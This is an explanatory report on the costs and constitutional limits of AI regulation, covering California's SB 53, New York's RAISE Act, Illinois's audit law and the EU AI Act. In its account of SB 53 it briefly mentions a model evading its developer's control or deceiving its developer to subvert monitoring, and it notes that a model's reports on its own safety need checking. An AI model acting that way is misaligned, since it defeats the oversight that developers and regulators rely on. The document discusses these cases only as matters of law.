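# What government regulation and security powers cost AI developers and researchers, and where the US Constitution limits them

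## The levers, the kinds of cost and the constitutional tests

Governments regulate AI developers and researchers with much the same tools they use on drug makers, banks and aircraft builders. They can demand information, send in auditors, require a licence, stop buying from a supplier, or investigate a person. Each of these powers, or levers, costs somebody money, time or freedom. In the United States, whoever bears the cost can usually ask a court whether the government had the right to impose it.

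Ten cases show how this has worked in practice. Five are state or EU laws: the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for frontier developers (the companies that train the most compute-intensive AI models); the EU's AI Act; the GDPR, the EU's privacy regulation; California's training-data law; and Colorado's AI Act. The other five are federal actions: reporting rules and subpoenas; the encryption export rules of the 1990s; the June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic; and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that investigated researchers with ties to China.

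### The levers

The mildest lever is usually a disclosure duty, which makes a company publish information so that buyers and outsiders can judge its product. California's AB 2013, for example, requires AI developers to post a summary of their training data, including its general sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material (Sokhansanj and Arnold, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, 2026).

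A reporting duty sends the information to a government office instead, so that a regulator can spot trouble early. American law has many such duties. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, lists several, including the duties of medical device makers to report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration and of corporations to report executive pay to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Agencies often publish what they receive, so a report can differ little from a disclosure. An audit adds an outsider who checks what a company says about itself, as accountants check the books of a listed firm.

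A licensing requirement forbids an act until the government approves it, which makes sense mainly where a mistake would be hard to undo. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses this scheme, drug approval and nuclear permits as models for licensing frontier AI. It proposes requiring developers to make a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough to release) before development begins. Similarly, a chip maker needs an export licence from the Commerce Department before it ships certain advanced processors to China. If speech itself requires a licence, the requirement may be a prior restraint, which is a restriction that stops speech before publication.

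A firm excluded from government contracts can still sell to everyone else. An agency can, for example, bar a supplier from bidding for new work after catching it padding its invoices. The justification is that a buyer, especially a military one, has to trust its suppliers. But the First Amendment limits the government's power to use its purchasing to retaliate against a supplier for what it has said.

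Governments can also act against individuals to protect public money or keep secrets from rival states. A physicist who leaves a foreign salary off a federal grant application may lose the grant and face a charge of making false statements, and a foreign student may be denied a visa.

### Five kinds of cost

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), an analysis of how firms might sidestep the EU AI Act, divides direct compliance cost into the legal work of understanding the rule and the engineering work of building its requirements into a model. Much of this cost is fixed. A legal memo costs about the same for a firm of twenty people as for a firm of twenty thousand, so it burdens the small firm far more. Legislators therefore often exempt small firms or models that are cheap to train. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more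 than $100 million to train. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats such thresholds as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny (roughly, danger) and what officials can measure. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also points out that high costs and heavy fines together push firms to obey the letter of a law while avoiding as much of it as they can. Low compliance spending may therefore mean either that the rule was cheap to follow or that the firm found a way around it.

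Delay is one kind of cost. If a model would earn $10 million a month and is released three months late, the developer loses or postpones $30 million in revenue, and its customers go three months without the product.

Lost innovation, talent and liberty are much harder to measure than legal bills and delays. A firm can document those, but no one has such records for a product that was never built. To estimate lost innovation, an economist needs a comparison group of similar firms or countries that the rule did not reach. A natural experiment, an event that changes the rules for some and not others, sometimes provides one, but the estimate then depends on how similar the groups were. Some of the missing products may also have been ones the public was better off without. Researchers who leave a country can be traced through their publications, but people also move for salaries and family, and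 counts of departures miss students who never applied.

Losses of liberty are even harder to measure. A scientist who decides not to publish, or a donor who decides not to give, leaves no record, and even a complete count of such decisions would not give them a monetary value. Courts mostly infer the effect. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* summarises a unanimous ruling in which the Supreme Court treated official demands for private donor information as inherently deterring protected association, even when only the government would see the names. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023) adds that disclosure to the public may chill more speech than disclosure to an agency alone.

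Whether any of the five kinds of cost justifies rejecting a rule depends on how much harm the rule prevents. Suppose that a reporting rule costs twenty developers $1 million a year each, or $20 million in total. If it lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point, it saves $50 million a year on average, which is more than it costs. If it lowers that chance by only a tenth of a point, it saves $5 million, which is less than it costs. For AI, usually nobody knows how much a rule would change the chance of an accident, and knowing the exact cost of compliance doesn't help to estimate it. American agencies have had to compare costs and benefits in this way for their major rules since 1993, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The executive order that requires this, quoted by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), directs agencies to compare a rule with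 the option of not regulating, and to include effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". The order does not bind state legislatures, which have written most of the American AI laws.

### The First Amendment tests

A rule can be well worth its cost and still be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects people from orders to speak as well as from orders to keep quiet, which is why a public school cannot make a pupil recite the Pledge of Allegiance. A law that makes a company publish facts about its product therefore regulates the company's speech, but that alone does not make the law unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure Requirements under the First Amendment* (2019) notes that food labels and securities filings are compelled speech too. The outcome depends on which test the court applies, because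 the government wins far more often under some tests than under others.

A court first asks whether the required statement is commercial speech, roughly speech that proposes a transaction or concerns only the economic interests of the speaker and its audience. If it is not, the court normally applies strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, with no less restrictive way to reach the same goal. California lost under this test in 2024 over a law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a company could have told consumers whether it moderates a category without having to define the category in a public report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges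 to Regulation of Social Media* (2026).

If the speech is commercial and the company has to state only uncontroversial facts about its own goods or services, the lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, may apply. It requires the disclosure to be reasonably related to a sufficient government interest and not unduly burdensome. A federal court upheld New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act under this test, according to *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*. The Act makes sellers tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

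Compliance costs matter constitutionally because courts consider whether a disclosure requirement is "unduly burdensome". Florida required platforms to give users a detailed justification for each post they removed. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, noted that platforms remove millions of posts a day and might owe millions or even billions of dollars if a court found their explanations inadequate. It thought the requirement was likely unconstitutional even under the lenient test. The Supreme Court later vacated the ruling on other grounds. The Congressional Research Service reports that some courts have treated significant implementation costs as a burden in themselves.

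Courts apply the Central Hudson test, named after a 1980 case about a utility's advertising, to commercial speech that does not qualify for Zauderer review. The government must show that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances it, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary. Oregon's drug-pricing law passed this test in *Stolfi*. The law requires manufacturers to report costs, profits and the reasons for the increase when the price of an expensive drug rises by 10 percent or more in a year. The judges did not decide whether Zauderer review applied, because the law passed the harder test.

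In a climate case from November 2026, the outcome depended heavily on how the court classified the required disclosures. California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Business groups asked for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the lawsuit over it continues, so the Ninth Circuit decided only who was likely to win. It treated the laws' requirements differently. Emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy were facts about the company that investors could use, so the court treated reporting them as commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court applied the intermediate test and credited studies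 in which such reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. Emissions by suppliers and customers were other people's conduct, so the court applied strict scrutiny to that reporting requirement, and the state is likely to lose on it.

SB 261 failed as well. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court objected to requiring companies to predict future legislation and lawsuits and to judge how climate change should shape their strategy. Some months earlier, Sokhansanj and Arnold had similarly advised legislators to ask for facts, not judgements. This distinction could matter a good deal for AI safety laws, because a developer's assessment of the risk from its own model is part fact and part prediction. The analogy with SB 261 is imperfect, though, because that assessment concerns the developer's own product.

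The doctrine is unsettled. Some judges would limit Zauderer's lenient test to disclosures that correct misleading advertising. Others disagree about what counts as controversial. Courts have refused to apply the test to cancer warnings because scientists dispute the risk, even though the warnings raised no political dispute.

Courts also have not settled how to treat reports that go to the government. The drug makers in *Stolfi* argued that every duty to file such reports faces strict scrutiny unless the report is commercial speech. Oregon argued that strict scrutiny applies only when a report forces the company into a political or ideological statement. The Ninth Circuit found Oregon's approach sounder, partly because thousands of routine reporting rules would otherwise need a constitutional defence, but it did not have to choose. A chart by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT,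 2025) puts disclosures about regulated conduct under rational basis review, which requires only a rational link to a legitimate purpose. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., used a similar standard in 2011 for investment managers' reports to the SEC. The Ninth Circuit, however, applied strict scrutiny to a California duty to report on possible harms to children, even though the reports were confidential.

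The Supreme Court may review *Stolfi*, as the drug makers have asked it to do. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, their petition challenges the use of intermediate scrutiny for reports meant to correct "information asymmetries" about products. In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its view, Scherer reports in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2026), filed a brief arguing that compelled speech typically calls for strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle. If the Court agreed, many AI disclosure laws would be much harder to defend.

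### Due process and statutory authority

The Fifth Amendment (for the federal government) and the Fourteenth (for the states) limit even levers that compel no speech. They forbid the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law, which in practice means notice of what the government alleges and a fair chance to answer. How much of a chance depends on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how pressing the government's interest is, so in an emergency officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Licensing schemes tend to include such procedures, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that these would sufficiently protect aggrieved AI developers.

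Due process also requires that a law be clear enough to obey. California barred online services from using manipulative designs that they know to be "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and the Ninth Circuit held the provision too vague. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and companies invoke it when a disclosure law threatens their trade secrets. That argument failed in *Stolfi*. By the end of 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, and Oregon had published none of them.

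An agency must also stay within the powers Congress gave it by statute and use them for the purposes Congress set. A court can set aside an order that goes beyond those limits without deciding a constitutional question. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable reading. This makes old statutes a riskier basis for new AI rules. States have their own legislative powers, but federal law can override state law (preemption), and the dormant Commerce Clause bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or unduly burdening it.

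All of these limits bind only American governments. Even an American developer cannot invoke the First Amendment against the EU AI Act in a European court. A developer can argue that the EU lacked the power under its treaties to pass the measure, that the measure violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (which protects expression and the freedom to conduct a business), or that it is disproportionate, meaning that it burdens the company more than its purpose justifies. European judges apply proportionality to nearly every kind of interference with a right. They weigh the burden on the company against the importance of the public aim in a single test, without first sorting speech into commercial and non-commercial.

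## California, New York and Illinois: what safety laws cost frontier developers

All three state safety laws for frontier developers grew out of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training began. It would then have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train such a model.

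The maximum fine would have been 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer that spent $500 million on training compute would have risked a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted firmer evidence, and appointed the expert group that wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

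### From licensing-style rules to disclosure

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk and then do what they said. It sets no safety standard and doesn't let the state block a release. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

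The law keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue threshold. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer and has some light duties. Most of the compliance work falls on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (counting affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Earlier drafts were tougher, with a $10 million maximum fine, a $100 million revenue threshold and independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped all three to meet opponents' objections.

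New York's RAISE Act went through much the same process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would soften it. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the amendments replaced a threshold based on compute cost with California's $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties. The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

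New York's RAISE Act requires essentially the same safety framework as California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The biggest difference is that developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Large developers must also register with New York's Department of Financial Services, name their major owners and pay a share of the programme's running costs. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, RAISE has no whistleblower protections, and it exempts universities doing academic research.

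Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and complained that Congress had been unwilling to pass a similar law (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Every large frontier developer must then hire an independent auditor each year. The fines are the same as New York's.

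DLA Piper (2026) explains that the audit covers only compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, and that the auditor must describe whether the developer complied and make recommendations. Because developers write their own frameworks, the auditor mostly checks whether a company keeps its own promises, which is much less work than establishing whether its model is safe. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that, after Anthropic and others raised concerns, legislators clarified who may act as an auditor and how to protect proprietary information.

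Developers might still challenge the laws in court, arguing that the published risk assessments are compelled speech or that the audits are searches. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the creation of a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

### The work SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer in California has to do the following:

- Write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, among them how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally.
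- Review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with the reasons for it.
- Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.
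- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Run an anonymous channel for employees who see a danger, investigate what they report and update them every month.
- Justify anything it redacts from a published document, and keep the full version for five years.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and respect whistleblower protections, but its transparency report can be little more than a product description, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

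The companies concerned were already doing much of this. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. A developer can also put the transparency report inside the system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. For such a company, the extra work is probably the quarterly summaries, the whistleblower process, the redaction records and a good deal of legal review. Legal review matters because California can now fine developers for breaking promises in their own frameworks that were once voluntary, so promising less may be the cheapest way to comply.

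Incident reports should take developers little time in most years because the definition of a critical incident is narrow. Theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can count without causing harm, but only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The narrow definition also means the state learns less about near misses.

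### What the cost estimates are worth

No developer appears to have published a measured cost of complying with any of these laws. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the other two do not apply yet. California's official analyses don't provide a compliance cost either. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) counted what SB 53 would cost the state but gave no figure for companies.

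*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) gives the only estimate for a single frontier developer under one of these bills. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked leading chatbots to read RAISE and estimate the hours of work it would require. He had already tried this method on other rules, for which *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) also collects official estimates. The table shows these figures together.

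| Estimate | Who produced it, and how | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year | California's Department of Justice, based on eight staff and outside consultants | The state's cost of enforcing SB 53 |
| $2.5 million | California's Government Operations Agency, without a breakdown | Planning a public computing cluster under SB 53 |
| 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year | Rinehart, using chatbots | One developer under an earlier, stricter version of RAISE |
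| 333 hours a year | Rinehart, dividing the Commerce Department's total of 5,000 hours among 15 firms | One developer under a proposed federal reporting rule |
| $570,000–$815,500 a year | Peko Wan, head of a cryptocurrency payments company, speaking to a trade publication | One company under the same federal rule |
| $2.0 billion in the first year, then $308–615 million a year | Economists working for California | Cybersecurity audits under the state's privacy law, all businesses together |

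Based on Rinehart's estimates of the hours required, complying with RAISE would cost between $60,000 and $1.1 million in the first year, depending on the number of hours and the hourly rate. California's economists assumed $56.40 an hour for a mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, while Rinehart found a market rate of $395 for some contract engineers. Even the top of the range is about 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, though it may not include an outside auditor's fee.

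These numbers deserve little confidence. The chatbots had no access to developers' payrolls, and their estimates varied widely, from 80 to 730 hours in the first year for one California rule on automated decisions. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" but still concludes from them that officials tend to underestimate costs. That follows only if the chatbots' estimates are more accurate than the officials', and nobody has checked either against real records. Official estimates have been unreliable too. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

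The cost of audits is even harder to estimate. California's cybersecurity audits are probably the closest comparison. The state's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, and the first-year total works out to about $38,000 per audited business if all of them needed an audit, or about $153,000 if only a quarter did. A frontier AI audit would presumably cost more, since few auditors know the field and the framework covers subjects as different as biological weapons and computer security.

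At the other extreme, HSBC has estimated that it spends $750–800 million a year complying with financial crime rules (quoted in O'Keefe and Frazier, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). But a bank has to screen enormous numbers of customers and payments, while a frontier developer only has to write about a handful of models.

The people who argued over SB 53 mostly described its costs without giving figures. Its sponsors called the requirements on large companies "minimal" compared with what those companies did voluntarily. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, predicted "a heavy administrative burden" for start-ups in a letter printed by the California Legislature (2025), but it was partly objecting to a compute-cost threshold that the amended bill no longer contained. Anthropic's support is better evidence, because the company has to pay the costs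 itself. But it had already published a framework, so its extra costs are lower than those of a rival without one, and it openly wanted a law that would stop competitors from cutting back on safety. Overall, the evidence is compatible with costs of anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million a year for a large developer.

### Why the laws exempt small firms

Suppose full compliance costs $5 million a year, which is higher than any of the single-company estimates above to leave room for audits and extra testing. A developer with $500 million in revenue, right at the threshold, would spend 1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $30 billion would spend 0.017 percent.

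If a start-up with $3 million in revenue had no exemption and paid only $300,000 because its models are simpler, it would still spend 10 percent of its revenue, perhaps the salaries of two engineers. A law without thresholds would therefore do the most harm to the firms least likely to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and would protect large developers from competition. The thresholds largely prevent this. RAISE does not apply at all to companies that only use or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

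A frontier developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on most of a $5 million cost for $2 million in extra revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors but few sales has only the light duties, however powerful its models are. California's maximum fine equals about 18 minutes of revenue for the $30 billion company, and a fifth of the assumed yearly cost of complying. Fines can accumulate, and a public lawsuit would embarrass a company that markets itself as trustworthy, but the deterrent is still far weaker than SB 1047's.

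Critics of the thresholds mainly object that a developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built influential models with a relatively small organisation. Newsom's own experts had also warned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics would miss small firms with powerful models and catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

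Compute thresholds also have problems. Training with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, according to O'Keefe and Frazier, but computing power keeps getting cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the same training run would cost $25 million by 2027, and the threshold would start to cover much smaller companies. Developers are also learning to get more out of each operation, so a dangerous model may eventually need fewer than 10^26. Reasoning models gain some of their ability from computation they do while answering questions, which a training threshold doesn't count.

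These are good criticisms, but basing the rules on risk instead would be expensive. A developer can work out how much compute it will use before training starts, but finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen currently takes extensive testing by human experts. O'Keefe and Frazier note that a large firm could manage such testing but a small one might not be able to afford it. If a law covered every risky model regardless of size, small developers would have to pay for the tests just to learn whether it applied to them. The business groups' demand for rules based on risk is therefore hard to reconcile with the Chamber of Progress's worry about start-ups. As a compromise, SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to the thresholds every year, and those could include tests of capability.

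### Three states, three sets of filings

The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that a developer anywhere in the world has to comply with the three states' laws if people there can use its models. Frontier developers therefore face all three laws and could have to report a serious incident to three governments. In New York and Illinois, they also have to file disclosure statements and pay administrative fees.

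Complying with all three laws probably doesn't cost three times as much as complying with one, because the expensive requirements are common to all of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine frameworks, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice, and found that every one called for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. A developer can write and publish a single framework. It can also investigate an incident once, meet New York's 72-hour deadline and send California an amended report when it knows more. The short deadline is still a burden, because it forces a company to report before it understands what happened. The business groups complained that even 15 days might be too few.

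A more serious worry is that the requirements will grow. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, but New York has given a new office in its financial regulator the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois added audits within a year of California dropping them, and a pending Michigan bill would require them too. A developer that budgets only for today's duties may well budget too little. So far, though, states have mostly avoided heavy requirements. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes that the heaviest state proposals failed and that the ones that became law resemble what the industry already did.

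Some opponents also predicted that research would move away. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, warned that laboratories might leave New York or stop working with its universities. It was criticizing an earlier version of RAISE, which would have held developers to an "unreasonable risk" standard for preventing misuse of models they had already given away. The final law is much closer to California's and exempts academic research. Leaving New York would not free a developer from RAISE unless it also gave up its customers there, because the law covers models deployed in the state as well as those developed there.

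### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

Much of this work consists of reading, testing and writing, which AI systems increasingly do well. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, argue that this reduces the trade-off between safety and innovation. AI tools could run safety tests, search a model for weaknesses, watch for incidents, draft transparency reports and track changes in the law. Small firms would benefit most, because software could do the work of lawyers and compliance staff they can't afford, which would weaken the case for exempting them. Something somewhat similar happened in American climate policy, where the cost of complying with the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan fell well below the first estimates, largely because renewable energy got cheaper.

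Cheaper compliance in the future doesn't help a company that has to comply now. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose "automatability triggers", clauses that delay a law until software can do most of the compliance work. In their example, a ban on exporting certain dangerous models would take effect only after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that identifies such models with error rates of at most 1 percent, for no more than $10,000 per test. Every firm could then count on low compliance costs from the day the law took effect.

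Automation wouldn't remove every cost. Some safety tests need people, software can't guard a data centre, and no tool can shorten a mandatory waiting period. Under the three state laws, someone still has to investigate an employee's complaint and decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the developer still has to pay the fees and the independent auditor. If a developer uses its own model to write the reports on that model's safety, the reports can't simply be trusted, so somebody has to check them. As drafting gets cheaper, checking will make up a larger share of the total cost.

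The triggers also have a weakness, which the people who proposed them acknowledge. An AI system might become able to help build a weapon before any tool can cheaply test for that ability, and the law would then not yet be in effect when the danger arrived. Legislators who fear acting too late have good reason to accept higher costs and start earlier, as all three states did.

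## The EU AI Act: forecast costs, delays and first enforcement

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, reaches far more companies than the American state laws. California, New York and Illinois regulate a handful of frontier developers, while the AI Act also covers a bank that scores loan applicants or a manufacturer that builds AI into a surgical robot. Companies outside Europe must comply if they sell there. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law by the EU's executive, justifies it partly on the grounds that it is often hard to find out why an AI system made a decision, so a person rejected for a job or a public benefit may never learn whether the decision was fair.

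### What the Act requires, and when

The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. But most of the compliance work concerns "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if a company sells it for a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or scoring credit.

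The seller of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, document how it works, log what it does, let people oversee it and make it suitably accurate, according to a summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation. The seller will also need written procedures for designing, testing and updating its products (a quality management system) and a check before sale that the product meets the rules (a conformity assessment).

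The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, that other companies build products on. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and the EU's legislators added one later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline of the law. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

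The Act treats the most powerful models as a "systemic risk", so their developers have extra duties. They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Developers that signed can reuse much of the work they do for the American state laws.

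| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight of the nine bans | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on apps that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| High-risk systems sold for the listed uses | Start on 2 December 2027 |
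| High-risk systems inside regulated products | Start on 2 August 2028 |

### Why the cost forecasts differ so much

Much of the argument about the Act's cost goes back to a single study, which the Commission paid for and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, led. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of meeting the planned law's five main requirements for one typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement involves, took time estimates from tables that Germany's statistical office uses to measure red tape, and discussed the results with companies and experts.

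The tasks came to about 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. A fifth of a full-time employee, security testing and a small purchase of data or software brought the total to €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the system's development cost. Making the system robust and accurate was the most expensive requirement, at €10,733, and following the rules on training data cost the least, at €2,763.

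A quality management system costs far more. The study put it at €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, though a company can share one among several products. A certificate from an outside body would add €16,800–23,000 per system, but the final Act lets most sellers of systems for the listed uses assess their own, so many will not need a certificate.

To estimate the cost for the whole economy, the researchers divided forecasts of European AI spending by €170,000 per system. The higher forecast, €66 billion in 2025, gives about 390,000 systems. At €29,277 per system, compliance would cost €11.4 billion that year. Under the lower forecast, it would cost €5.5 billion. Both totals assume that the law covers every AI system and that companies would do none of the required work without it. The researchers then estimated that by 2025 the work firms did anyway would cut the cost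 by 36 percent, and assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. These changes lowered the 2025 estimate to €347–726 million.

A few months later, Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, predicted that the law would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft law as too restrictive. He started from the CEPS study to calculate his total. Adding up the study's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 shows how the two sides could reach such different estimates.

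| Assumptions | Higher spending forecast | Lower spending forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI system, and no work that firms would do anyway | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| Every AI system, minus work that firms would do anyway | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| Only 10 percent of systems, minus work that firms would do anyway | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

The Center's total matches the highest figure in the table. Subtracting work that firms do anyway removes less than a quarter of it. Nearly all the rest of the gap comes from the share of systems the law covers.

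CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) made both points in reply and criticized "grossly exaggerated" figures. The Commission expected 5–15 percent of systems to be high-risk. The Center had counted whole sectors, such as education and health, and arrived at about 35 percent of the economy. But the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers a system that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not one that plans the timetable.

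CEPS is right about the total. Even if 35 percent of systems were high-risk and firms would have done none of the compliance work without the Act, the five-year cost would be €11 billion, about a third of the Center's figure. A 17 percent cost on a tenth of systems adds only 1.7 percent to total AI spending, so a 20 percent fall in investment is hard to believe.

The Center has a better case on small firms. It said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thought this figure was probably the upper estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year, and objected that only a company without such a system would pay the full amount. But small firms are the least likely to have one, and €400,000 is 4 percent of a year's sales for a firm with €10 million in turnover. Renda and colleagues had themselves warned that the expense might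 keep new companies out of high-risk AI. They also quoted a lower estimate of €80,000–160,000 for an organisation with 100 employees.

The CEPS total also has weaknesses, most of which make it too low. It leaves out lawyers' and consultants' fees. It assumes a wage of €32 an hour, which looks low compared with the $56.40 that California's economists assumed for compliance work. Doubling the wage would raise the yearly cost per system to about €40,000. The researchers based the 36 percent discount on a rough proxy. They assumed that industries that use more data would be better prepared, and that the best prepared would save half the cost.

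The totals also leave out quality management systems. If 5,000 companies each had to build one for €193,000, the bottom of the study's range, they would spend nearly €1 billion, more than the study's highest estimate for high-risk systems in 2025 (€726 million). The real cost could therefore be several times what CEPS calculated and still be far below the Center's figure.

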